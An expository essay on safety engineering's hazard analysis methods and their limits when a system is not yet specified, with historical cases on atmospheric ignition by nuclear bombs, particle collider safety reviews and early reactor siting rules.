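# Hazard analysis for systems whose capabilities are not yet specified

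## What a hazard analysis needs to know about a system

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, analysts try to work out how a system could cause harm before it does, so that designers, operators and regulators can remove the danger or guard against it. Engineers developed most of the standard methods between the 1940s and the 1970s for systems such as aircraft, missiles and chemical plants. These methods assume that someone can describe the system to the analyst, but for some technologies nobody can. In 1942 physicists had to ask what an atomic bomb might do before anyone had designed one, and since 2023 AI companies have written safety rules for models they had not yet trained.

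A loss is harm to something that people value, such as a life, a river, a mission or a company's reputation. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches the newest of the methods below, let the people with a stake in the system decide which losses count. A hazard is a state of a system, or a property of a thing, that can lead to harm when conditions are unfavourable. A toxic leak from a plant is a hazard even on a day when the wind carries the gas out to sea. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Rausand (2005), in *Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, gives typical scales for both, with five classes of frequency, from once a month or more down to once in a thousand years or less, and four classes of severity. An analyst can know a hazard without knowing the risk, and when the design is missing, the frequencies are usually the first thing the analyst can't estimate.

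### The standard methods

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, the analyst records in a table the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Leveson and Thomas point out that this method assumes that accidents come from parts that fail, and that one can study the parts separately and add up the results.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, starts from a drawing of the plant. The British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, according to IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*. A team divides the drawing into sections, typically lines and vessels according to the consultancy Primatech, and states what the designers intend to happen in each. The team then works through a list of guide words. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* lists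 seven: no, less, more, part of, as well as, reverse and other than. The team combines each word with a quantity such as flow or pressure to identify a deviation from the designers' intention. It records the deviations in a table with their causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

To build a fault tree, an analyst picks one unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and works backwards to find the combinations of failures that would produce it, joining them with AND and OR. For instance, moisture might corrode the tank and weaken the metal until the operating pressure ruptures it. The analyst needs a fairly detailed design to find these combinations, and failure rates to calculate the event's probability. Reactor engineers later used such chains of failures to build probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often accidents will happen.

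Preliminary hazard analysis is done at the start of a project and needs less information about the system. Ericson (1969), in *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, set out Boeing's version. The analyst looks for hazardous elements, which are things that are dangerous in themselves or in combination, and traces how each could lead to an accident. For example, hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, is a hazardous element. Uncontained hydrazine near people is a hazardous condition, and people breathing the vapour is the accident. At each step the analyst looks for the event that would trigger the next. The output is a table with a severity class for each hazard and a list of preventive measures, which serve as the project's first safety requirements.

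Nancy Leveson's group at MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to cover accidents in which no component fails. For example, software on the Mars Polar Lander mistook false signals from sensors in the landing legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. An STPA team begins by identifying the losses and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws a control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives orders to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Next, the team checks the orders for unsafe control actions. An order may be unsafe because it is missing when needed, causes harm when given, comes too early, too late or out of sequence, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the team develops loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a sound order might not be carried out. The analysis produces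 a list of design constraints, for example that an automatic brake must not engage during a normal takeoff.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and more. They are advocates for their own method, so their claim warrants some skepticism. A few of the comparisons are more convincing because the analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause.

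All five are design-based methods: the analyst needs a description of the system's parts, flows or controls.

### A dosing pump with and without its drawing

Take a small waterworks that disinfects its water with sodium hypochlorite, in effect strong bleach. A pump draws the bleach from a tank and pushes it through a thin line into the water main. The main carries 100 cubic metres an hour, and the works wants 2 milligrams of chlorine in each litre, which comes to 200 grams of chlorine an hour. The bleach holds 125 grams of chlorine per litre, so the pump has to deliver 1.6 litres an hour. That is the design intention for the dosing line. A controller reads a flow meter on the main and sets the pump's speed, a non-return valve keeps mains water out of the line, the tank has a low-level alarm, and a chlorine analyser sits downstream. Three rows of a HAZOP might look like this:

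| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Tank runs empty; pump trips; gas from the bleach blocks the suction line | Untreated water reaches the town | Low-level alarm; chlorine analyser |
| More flow | Flow meter reads high, so the controller speeds up the pump | Water with too much chlorine reaches the town | Chlorine analyser |
| Reverse flow | Pump stops and the non-return valve sticks open | Mains water dilutes the bleach and overfills the tank | None on the drawing |

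If the town had no drawing and had decided only that it wanted disinfected water, there would be no causes or safeguards to list, because there would be no tank, meter or pump to fail. Two of the consequences, untreated water and overtreated water, would remain, since they follow from the purpose and would be bad whatever the equipment. The reverse-flow row would be gone, because that hazard existed only where a pipe joined a tank of bleach to a pressurised main. If the town later chose ultraviolet lamps, there would be no bleach to dilute. Without the figure of 1.6 litres an hour, there would also be no way to tell how much "more" is too much.

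Take away the purpose as well and the table is blank. "No" and "more" are departures from an intention, and nobody has stated one.

### How early engineers can start

There is still good reason to start early. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the concept stage. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites the same report but gives the range as 70 to 80 per cent. The exact number probably deserves little weight, but few engineers would dispute that changing a design on paper costs less than changing it after the system is built.

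The simplest early tool is the checklist. Ericson printed four, including one of 21 energy sources that ranges from fuels and springs to falling objects, but still wanted analysts to compare them with customer requirements, concept drawings, block diagrams and draft procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its approach in *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), part of its ASEMS safety guidance for equipment projects. A project team starts from the "concept of use" in the users' requirements and works through checklists and the accident history of similar systems. The ministry tells teams not to rely on a checklist alone unless the installation is a standard one. A checklist can contain only hazards that somebody has already thought of. The 2022 revision added interference with the signals that equipment uses to fix its position or the time, decades after satellite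 navigation was introduced. Ericson accepted that new kinds of hardware would bring new hazards and require longer lists, and Rausand lists the need for analysts to foresee the hazards themselves as a drawback of preliminary hazard analysis.

Fleming and Leveson give an example of a preliminary hazard analysis with little useful detail. The US Federal Aviation Administration was planning to have aircraft follow computed paths in space and time, called trajectories, instead of clearances that controllers issue one at a time. The analysis of this plan noted that a controller might enter a trajectory change incorrectly, and listed the cause as "human error". For software, it listed the cause as software error and the remedy as extensive testing. Fleming and Leveson object that hardware, software or people cause every hazard, so such entries give a designer nothing to work with.

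Their alternative, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, starts from a concept of operations, a mostly prose document about how people will use the future system. The analyst goes through it passage by passage and decides whether each thing mentioned acts as a controller, actuator, sensor or controlled process in a control loop. The analyst then combines the loops into a control structure and checks it for safety duties that nobody holds or that conflict with other goals, loops with a missing part, and controllers that could issue contradictory orders.

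Applying the method to the trajectory plan showed that two of the controllers' duties, keeping aircraft apart and keeping them on their trajectories, could conflict, because an order to return to a trajectory could send one aircraft towards another. Fleming and Leveson proposed that separation should always take precedence in the procedures, the software and the screen layout. They also noticed that a flight could receive approved trajectories from both air traffic control and its airline's dispatchers, and proposed a rule against the two negotiating with it at once. These findings are specific enough for a designer to use, but they come from the method's inventors, and since the system was still on paper, no accident record could show whether the analysis had found the hazards that mattered most.

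How early plain STPA can start is less settled. In 2015 Fleming and Leveson held that it suited more mature designs, so they developed another method. Three years later Leveson (2018), in *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, used STPA to produce safety requirements before there was any architecture. Leveson and Thomas say the bare minimum is one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and their own early diagram has just three boxes, for the pilot, the automation and the aircraft. They note that the only design decision in it is that the system will be an aircraft, with the general functions of any aircraft. But that decision lets the analyst draw on a century of experience with flying, which is how they already know that braking during takeoff is dangerous.

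Aviation also has a method for finding hazards that come from changes around a system rather than from the system itself. By 2008 the Future Aviation Safety Team, a European group, had catalogued about 220 "areas of change" likely to affect flying, in domains such as crew, airports and maintenance. Analysts check a proposed future operation against each entry using set questions. They ask whether the change could combine with another to create a new hazard, and whether it would disable a safeguard, break a design assumption or leave operators less skilled.

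One version of the method starts with a brainstorm. A controller and a pilot who did not help develop the operation name as many hazards as they can, and a moderator forbids all criticism. This can catch problems that a search for failures misses, such as controllers coming to rely too heavily on an alarm that works perfectly. The session still opens with a briefing on the operation's objective, layout, roles, procedures and equipment. Each entry in the catalogue is also a forecast, such as the arrival of fleets of small personal jets, so mistakes in the forecasts carry over into the analysis.

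Analysts need a stated purpose in every one of these cases. Leveson and Thomas define a system as components that act together towards a goal, and their test for a hazard also depends on that goal. Under this test, "aircraft too close to another aircraft" is a hazard but "aircraft in flight" is not, because even though an aircraft in flight could crash, flying is its purpose. Someone who did not know what aircraft were for could not make this distinction.

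### Three degrees of missing specification

Specification can be missing to three degrees, and different tools survive in each.

When a system has an *unknown design*, people know what it is for but have not chosen how to build it. The town that wants disinfected water is one example, and the trajectory plan was another. Analysts can already list losses and hazards and write constraints for whatever design is chosen, as they do in early-concept STPA.

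When a system has *unknown performance*, analysts know what kind of system it will be, but not how strongly or reliably it will act. Suppose the town wants to put a newly synthesised disinfectant through an ordinary pump. Analysts could draw the pipework and fill in many of the HAZOP rows, but they would not know what dose would make people ill or what the disinfectant would turn into in river water. Leveson and Thomas leave similar blanks in their examples, where a brake must act within "TBD" seconds of touchdown. Aircraft designers can fill that blank by calculation and test. But until analysts know the harmful dose of the new disinfectant, they may be unable to tell whether there is a serious hazard at all.

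A system has *unknown abilities* if nobody can list what it will be able to do until someone has built it and tried it out. This may be true of an organism with a new combination of genes or a general-purpose AI model, though engineers have tried to apply the standard methods to such models since 2022. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but these types cover only the ways in which a given action can be unsafe. They don't help an analyst who has no list of actions to start from.

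Waiting would fill in most of the gaps, but it would also make the technology harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, and he advised people to prefer technologies that they could easily correct after a mistake. That is good advice when the first mistake is small, but when it might be very large or permanent, somebody has to say something useful about the harm in advance, with whatever knowledge is available.

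### Five tests for a warning

People have issued such warnings for more than eighty years, and it is easy to admire the ones that came true in hindsight. Five questions, called the foresight tests, help compare the warnings more fairly.

1. Did someone write the warning down before the event? After an accident its cause tends to look obvious, and vague worries turn into predictions in the retelling.
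2. Was it specific enough to be wrong? "Human error" was not. Leveson and Thomas recount a battery manufacturer's estimate that cells in an airliner's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The estimate was badly off, but it was a real estimate, and events could correct it.
3. Was it right about the mechanism? Safeguards act on causes, so a correct harm with the wrong cause may lead to the wrong safeguard. The designers of that airliner had foreseen battery smoke and provided fans and valves to clear it. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the valves.
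4. Did it change a decision? An accurate warning that nobody used is a credit to its author and protected no one.
5. What did false alarms cost? In a brainstorm an extra hazard costs a line on a flip chart. The bill is higher once people stop research, pay for equipment they did not need, or learn to ignore the next warning.

A warning's influence can make its accuracy hard to judge. If designers heed the warning and change the system, and no accident follows, it is hard to tell whether the warning saved lives or was never needed. Answering that requires other evidence, such as a test on the old design or an accident at a site that made no change.

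A warning about a system that nobody has built is an *untested warning*. Events have neither confirmed nor refuted it, and the lack of an accident isn't evidence either way. An analyst can still check when the warning was written, how specific it was, whether anyone acted on it, and what that cost. The question about the mechanism has to stay open, except where a calculation or a laboratory experiment can answer part of it.

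## Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere? Bounding calculations from 1942

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The bomb would run on fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Enrico Fermi had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller now asked whether a bomb that could make deuterium fuse might also fuse nitrogen in the air, with each layer of burning air heating the next until the whole atmosphere had burned.

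In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer called ignition of the atmosphere a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer on his return. Compton never saw Bethe's numbers. In his memoir, cited in Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe from ignition.

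By the time of the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fermi offered joking bets that day on whether the air would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind and that he worried only about the initiator, a part he had helped design.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the magazine *American Weekly*. According to Kent's summary of her report in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, but calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

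It is hard to believe that either number was calculated. Kent found no basis for a probability in the surviving analysis. When he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had instead blamed Buck, writing that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, because Compton never seems to have corrected a story that made him look reckless.

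If so, the three-in-a-million figure is better evidence of the risk Compton was willing to take than of the actual risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

### The 1946 calculation

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946, a year after Trinity, in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). It is a bounding calculation, which makes every uncertain assumption in the dangerous direction and checks whether harm is still impossible. They wrote that they would be "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

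A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The calculations therefore compared the energy gained and lost per second per nitrogen nucleus.

To estimate the energy gain, the physicists first looked for the worst reaction. Oxygen and the rare gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen, so they would yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways, and the physicists assumed that every fusion would produce magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Burning one carbon atom releases about four electronvolts.

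They then needed the cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, which determines how often collisions lead to fusion. They had no measurements, so they assumed 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This is roughly the full geometric size of the colliding nuclei, so in effect every pair that touched would fuse. They also calculated a milder case in which fusion becomes rarer at low energies because the positively charged nuclei repel each other.

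Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies. At a temperature of 10 MeV, about 116 billion degrees, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. Air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. Each fusion uses up two nuclei, so the gain per nucleus is half the product of density, cross section, speed and energy released:

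½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second

Fast nuclei lose some of their energy to the surrounding electrons, which emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The electrons radiate faster as they get hotter, and they settle at a temperature below that of the nuclei, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

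The paper calls the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the safety factor. If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. It is very large at modest temperatures, because few nuclei can overcome their repulsion. It falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV. The paper calls this "disquieting", and 1.6 is a thin margin for the survival of life on Earth, although the calculation already assumed the highest possible gain.

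Heating the air that much would also be extremely hard. The alpha particles that carry the heat would escape from a small pocket of air before sharing their energy. They travel about 57 metres through air, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius, which contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. Heating those nuclei to 10 MeV would take the energy of about 18,000 megatons of TNT, even if the electrons took none of it. Trinity released about 0.02 megatons, and *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could go into this kind of heating, so Trinity fell short by a factor of nearly 100 million. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the required bomb size as more than 1,000 cubic metres.

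Turning nitrogen into carbon and oxygen would need much less heat than the reaction that makes magnesium. The products would stop sooner, so a sphere of about 7 metres would be large enough, and heating its nuclei would take only about 33 megatons, a yield that a hydrogen bomb later exceeded. But this reaction also releases less energy, so the safety factor would be higher than 1.6. In both cases, once the hot region is large, the X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, which should quench any fire within a few hundred metres.

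"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends less confidently than it begins. It allows for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. It calls for more work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

Bethe had made a different case to the public that March, when the US Navy was preparing to test bombs against ships. Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an atomic bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and even at that temperature the reactions take millions of years. He admitted that nobody had measured the inside of a star, so he used the comparison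 only as support for the calculation. He also said that any improved bomb would need a new study before its first test.

### Measurements, larger bombs and missed reactions

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, who worked on it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than the assumed cross section of 2 barns had implied, so the assumption had erred on the side of caution, as intended.

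Bomb yields grew by a factor of more than 2,000, reaching 50 megatons with the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba in 1961, without igniting the atmosphere. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could support a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

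Bomb tests did change the atmosphere in a way that LA-602 had not covered. Bombs release many neutrons, and a neutron that strikes nitrogen can turn it into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and enters plants and animals. By the 1960s, the tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had checked only whether neutrons striking nitrogen would add heat. They concluded that these reactions would not, and did not consider where the carbon would go.

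The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons. Its designers at Los Alamos had expected 4 to 8 because they missed a reaction in the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But lithium-7 also produced tritium when fast neutrons struck it. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

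The Bravo figure was a best estimate and LA-602 was a bound, so the error in the first doesn't refute the second. But the Bravo yield was two to four times what these specialists had predicted because they left out one reaction, and an error of even a factor of two would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. An error of that size would have made little difference to the huge shortfall in the energy needed to heat the air, so that part of the argument deserves more trust.

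### Particle colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

Half a century later, Bethe's comparison with the stars became physicists' main answer to fears about particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three catastrophes. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. Or they might make a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

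Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing such collisions for billions of years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected Earth. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural ones destroyed space, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Unlike LA-602's argument, this one doesn't depend on a list of possible reactions, so it can cover physics that nobody has thought of. But it holds only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every respect that matters.

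For strangelets, cosmic-ray collisions were an imperfect match for those at RHIC. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface without destroying it. But RHIC would use gold, and its beams would meet head-on, which can leave products nearly at rest. The products of a cosmic-ray collision move at high speed, so a strangelet might break up in lunar soil before it could do any damage. A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, based their bound on collisions in open space instead. Strangelets made there would drift into new stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few stellar explosions for that to happen often. This bound fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to be dangerous on Earth.

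Jaffe and colleagues objected that critics can always find a loophole in a bound if they may use "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions in pursuit of a worst case scenario". They relied on theory, which requires four separate unlikely things to be true before a strangelet can do harm. Their objection raises a real difficulty for any bounding calculation, because an analyst who exaggerates every danger must still judge where to stop.

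Kent criticized how both groups had used their bounds. The Brookhaven reviewers first said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this and tightened the figures after he objected, but by his account the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version. The weakest of the revised bounds, one in 100,000 over ten years, allows for an expected 60,000 deaths in a population of six billion. The bound from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁸, allows for 120. Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be far lower or zero. He objected that nobody had agreed beforehand how low the bound had to be. By comparison with the rules for radiation, he suggested a limit of one chance in 10¹⁵ a year.

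The first safety report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, appeared in 2003. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the report relied on black holes evaporating at once, an effect that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. Critics asked what would happen if he was wrong. CERN commissioned a second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which put more weight on cosmic rays. About 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors would each see about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already produced about 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth as the LHC's whole programme would.

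A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made at the LHC might stay inside it, so the reviewers again had to account for slow products. They answered that most of these black holes would carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth whatever their speed. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays would still stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see old ones. In the remaining cases, the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years.

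### When the argument itself may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure should not reassure anyone much. A calculation gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

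P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, that one argument of this quality in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if this argument has such a flaw. The second term, the chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs, is then one in a million, and the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported risk. The table keeps the report's figure of one in a billion and varies the other two probabilities.

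| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not apply | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 in a billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 11 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues took their flaw rate from retractions of scientific papers. In one statistical model, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. The strangelet bound from exploding stars needed about 30 steps, and even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The RHIC safety argument did contain a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that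 has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They repaired the argument and still found a risk below one in 10¹² a year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. The second term, the probability that the safety argument is flawed times the chance of disaster given a flaw, then has to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a number that low.

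Most of the disagreement is about that last quantity, which the formula does not supply. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about their own bounds, noting that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray argument do not make strangelets more likely. The bottom row of the table shows the result if they are right.

Critics have also objected that the correction would make even dropping a pencil look dangerous, since no argument that it is safe can be certain. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil might just as well end the world, so the two chances cancel. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the similar case of someone who has misunderstood how a lottery works and has no reason to think the mistake favours one ticket over another. A collider differs because there is at least a proposed mechanism by which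 running it could cause a disaster. To the complaint that extra uncertainty could equally well lower the risk, Ord and colleagues answer that a risk of one in a billion can hardly fall any further. They also apply the argument to their own paper, and find that even if it is 90 per cent likely to be wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion still rises to about one in 10 million.

"Probing the Improbable" recommends combining independent arguments, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. It praises the study behind the 2008 LHC review for making separate arguments from black hole evaporation, charge and the survival of dense stars. The case against atmospheric ignition now has the same structure. Even if the radiation losses in LA-602 were wrong, a bomb would still have to heat an enormous volume of air, and the Oak Ridge measurements would still be valid.

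### The foresight tests

The written record of the ignition warning is incomplete. Bethe did his calculations in 1942, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but the version that outsiders can check dates from 1946, the year after the Trinity test. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to read it. The safety reviews for particle colliders were published before the machines started.

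LA-602 is very specific. It names the reaction, the cross section, the temperature and the ratio, and Oak Ridge could test its most important assumption. The mechanism Teller feared was physically real, and the calculation correctly showed why it would not ignite the atmosphere. The calculation relied on the composition of the air and a physical limit on how often nuclei can react, so it did not need a bomb design. Robert Freitas later looked for similar limits for self-replicating machines. The carbon-14 shows that such a narrow question can miss other hazards. The collider warnings are harder to assess. Both machines have run without disaster, but they almost certainly would have done so even if the risk had been one in 10,000.

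The warning prompted Oppenheimer to travel across the country and led to an accelerator at Oak Ridge, but it did not stop or change the Trinity test. The collider reviews helped get RHIC approved, and public pressure led to a better argument for the LHC.

Resolving Teller's false alarm took only some theorists' time and a set of measurements that astrophysicists also found useful. But the story persisted. After Buck's article, it resurfaced in the *Bulletin* in 1975, and in 1991 Bethe was still explaining to Horgan why it was "absolute nonsense".

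## Reactors before there was accident experience, 1947–1979

The physicists who worried in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere could look for a law of nature that ruled it out, but engineers had no such law to rely on when they began to build nuclear reactors. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms into highly radioactive fragments, called fission products, which could kill people downwind if enough escaped. Nobody knew how this would happen, or how often, because no reactor had yet had a serious accident.

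In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) created the Reactor Safeguard Committee to examine the hazards of its reactors. The committee's first chairman was Edward Teller, who had earlier raised the concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva, McCullough, Mills and Teller explained that there were no accident statistics of the kind insurers use. They thought it "exceedingly lucky" that no runaway reactor had killed anyone. They wrote that absolute safety was impossible, so the aim had to be an acceptable calculated risk, and deciding what was acceptable took judgement.

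They did understand the physics of one dangerous accident. Fission products go on producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped. For a reactor that has run for a long time at a heat output P₀, the output t seconds after shutdown is about

P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

An hour after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce about 40 megawatts, and a day later more than 20. If the cooling fails, this heat can melt the fuel. McCullough and his co-authors recommended emergency cooling systems and gas-tight buildings.

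### The exclusion radius

The committee's first safeguard was distance. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, report that it had a rule of thumb by 1948. It set the rule out in a 1950 report known as WASH-3:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Only the operator's staff would live inside this radius. To derive it, the committee imagined the worst accident it could at a reactor with no containment building, in which half of the fission products escaped in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to leave. The committee exaggerated the release, as in a bounding calculation, but accepted that someone at the edge of the zone would receive 300 roentgens of radiation, a dose that kills some of the people exposed to it.

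A 10-megawatt reactor produces 10,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the radius is one mile. A power station that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3 million kilowatts, and needs a radius of about 17 miles. That circle covers about 940 square miles, roughly three times the land area of New York City.

The rule was very useful because the analyst needed to know only the reactor's power. The stock of fission products depends mainly on power, however the pipes and pumps are arranged. Outside the exclusion zone, the committee defined a second area where people could live but there should be no large towns or important industry. It could not write a formula for the size of this area because the danger depended on the reactor type and on local winds, water and geology.

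Isolation suited the government's remote sites at Hanford in Washington state and in Idaho, but electricity companies wanted to build close to their customers to save on transmission lines. General Electric found a solution when it designed a reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighbouring cities, and enclosed it in a large steel structure. Almost every later American power reactor had a containment building. In 1956 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, told Congress that containment would probably replace or supplement isolation.

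### One assumed release

Regulators then had to decide what the containment must withstand, without the kind of accident experience that had informed boiler codes. Mazuzan and Walker point out that people had used boilers for more than a century, with many accidents, before American engineers adopted a standard code in 1915. Reactor designs were still changing from one application to the next, so the AEC judged each application separately.

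Reviewers at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked each applicant to identify a maximum credible accident, the worst accident the analysts thought believable, and to show that the safeguards would protect the public from it. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. In *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (December 1960), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, advised against putting detailed numbers for sites into a regulation so early. The AEC still adopted a siting rule in 1962, but put the numbers in a separate technical report, TID-14844.

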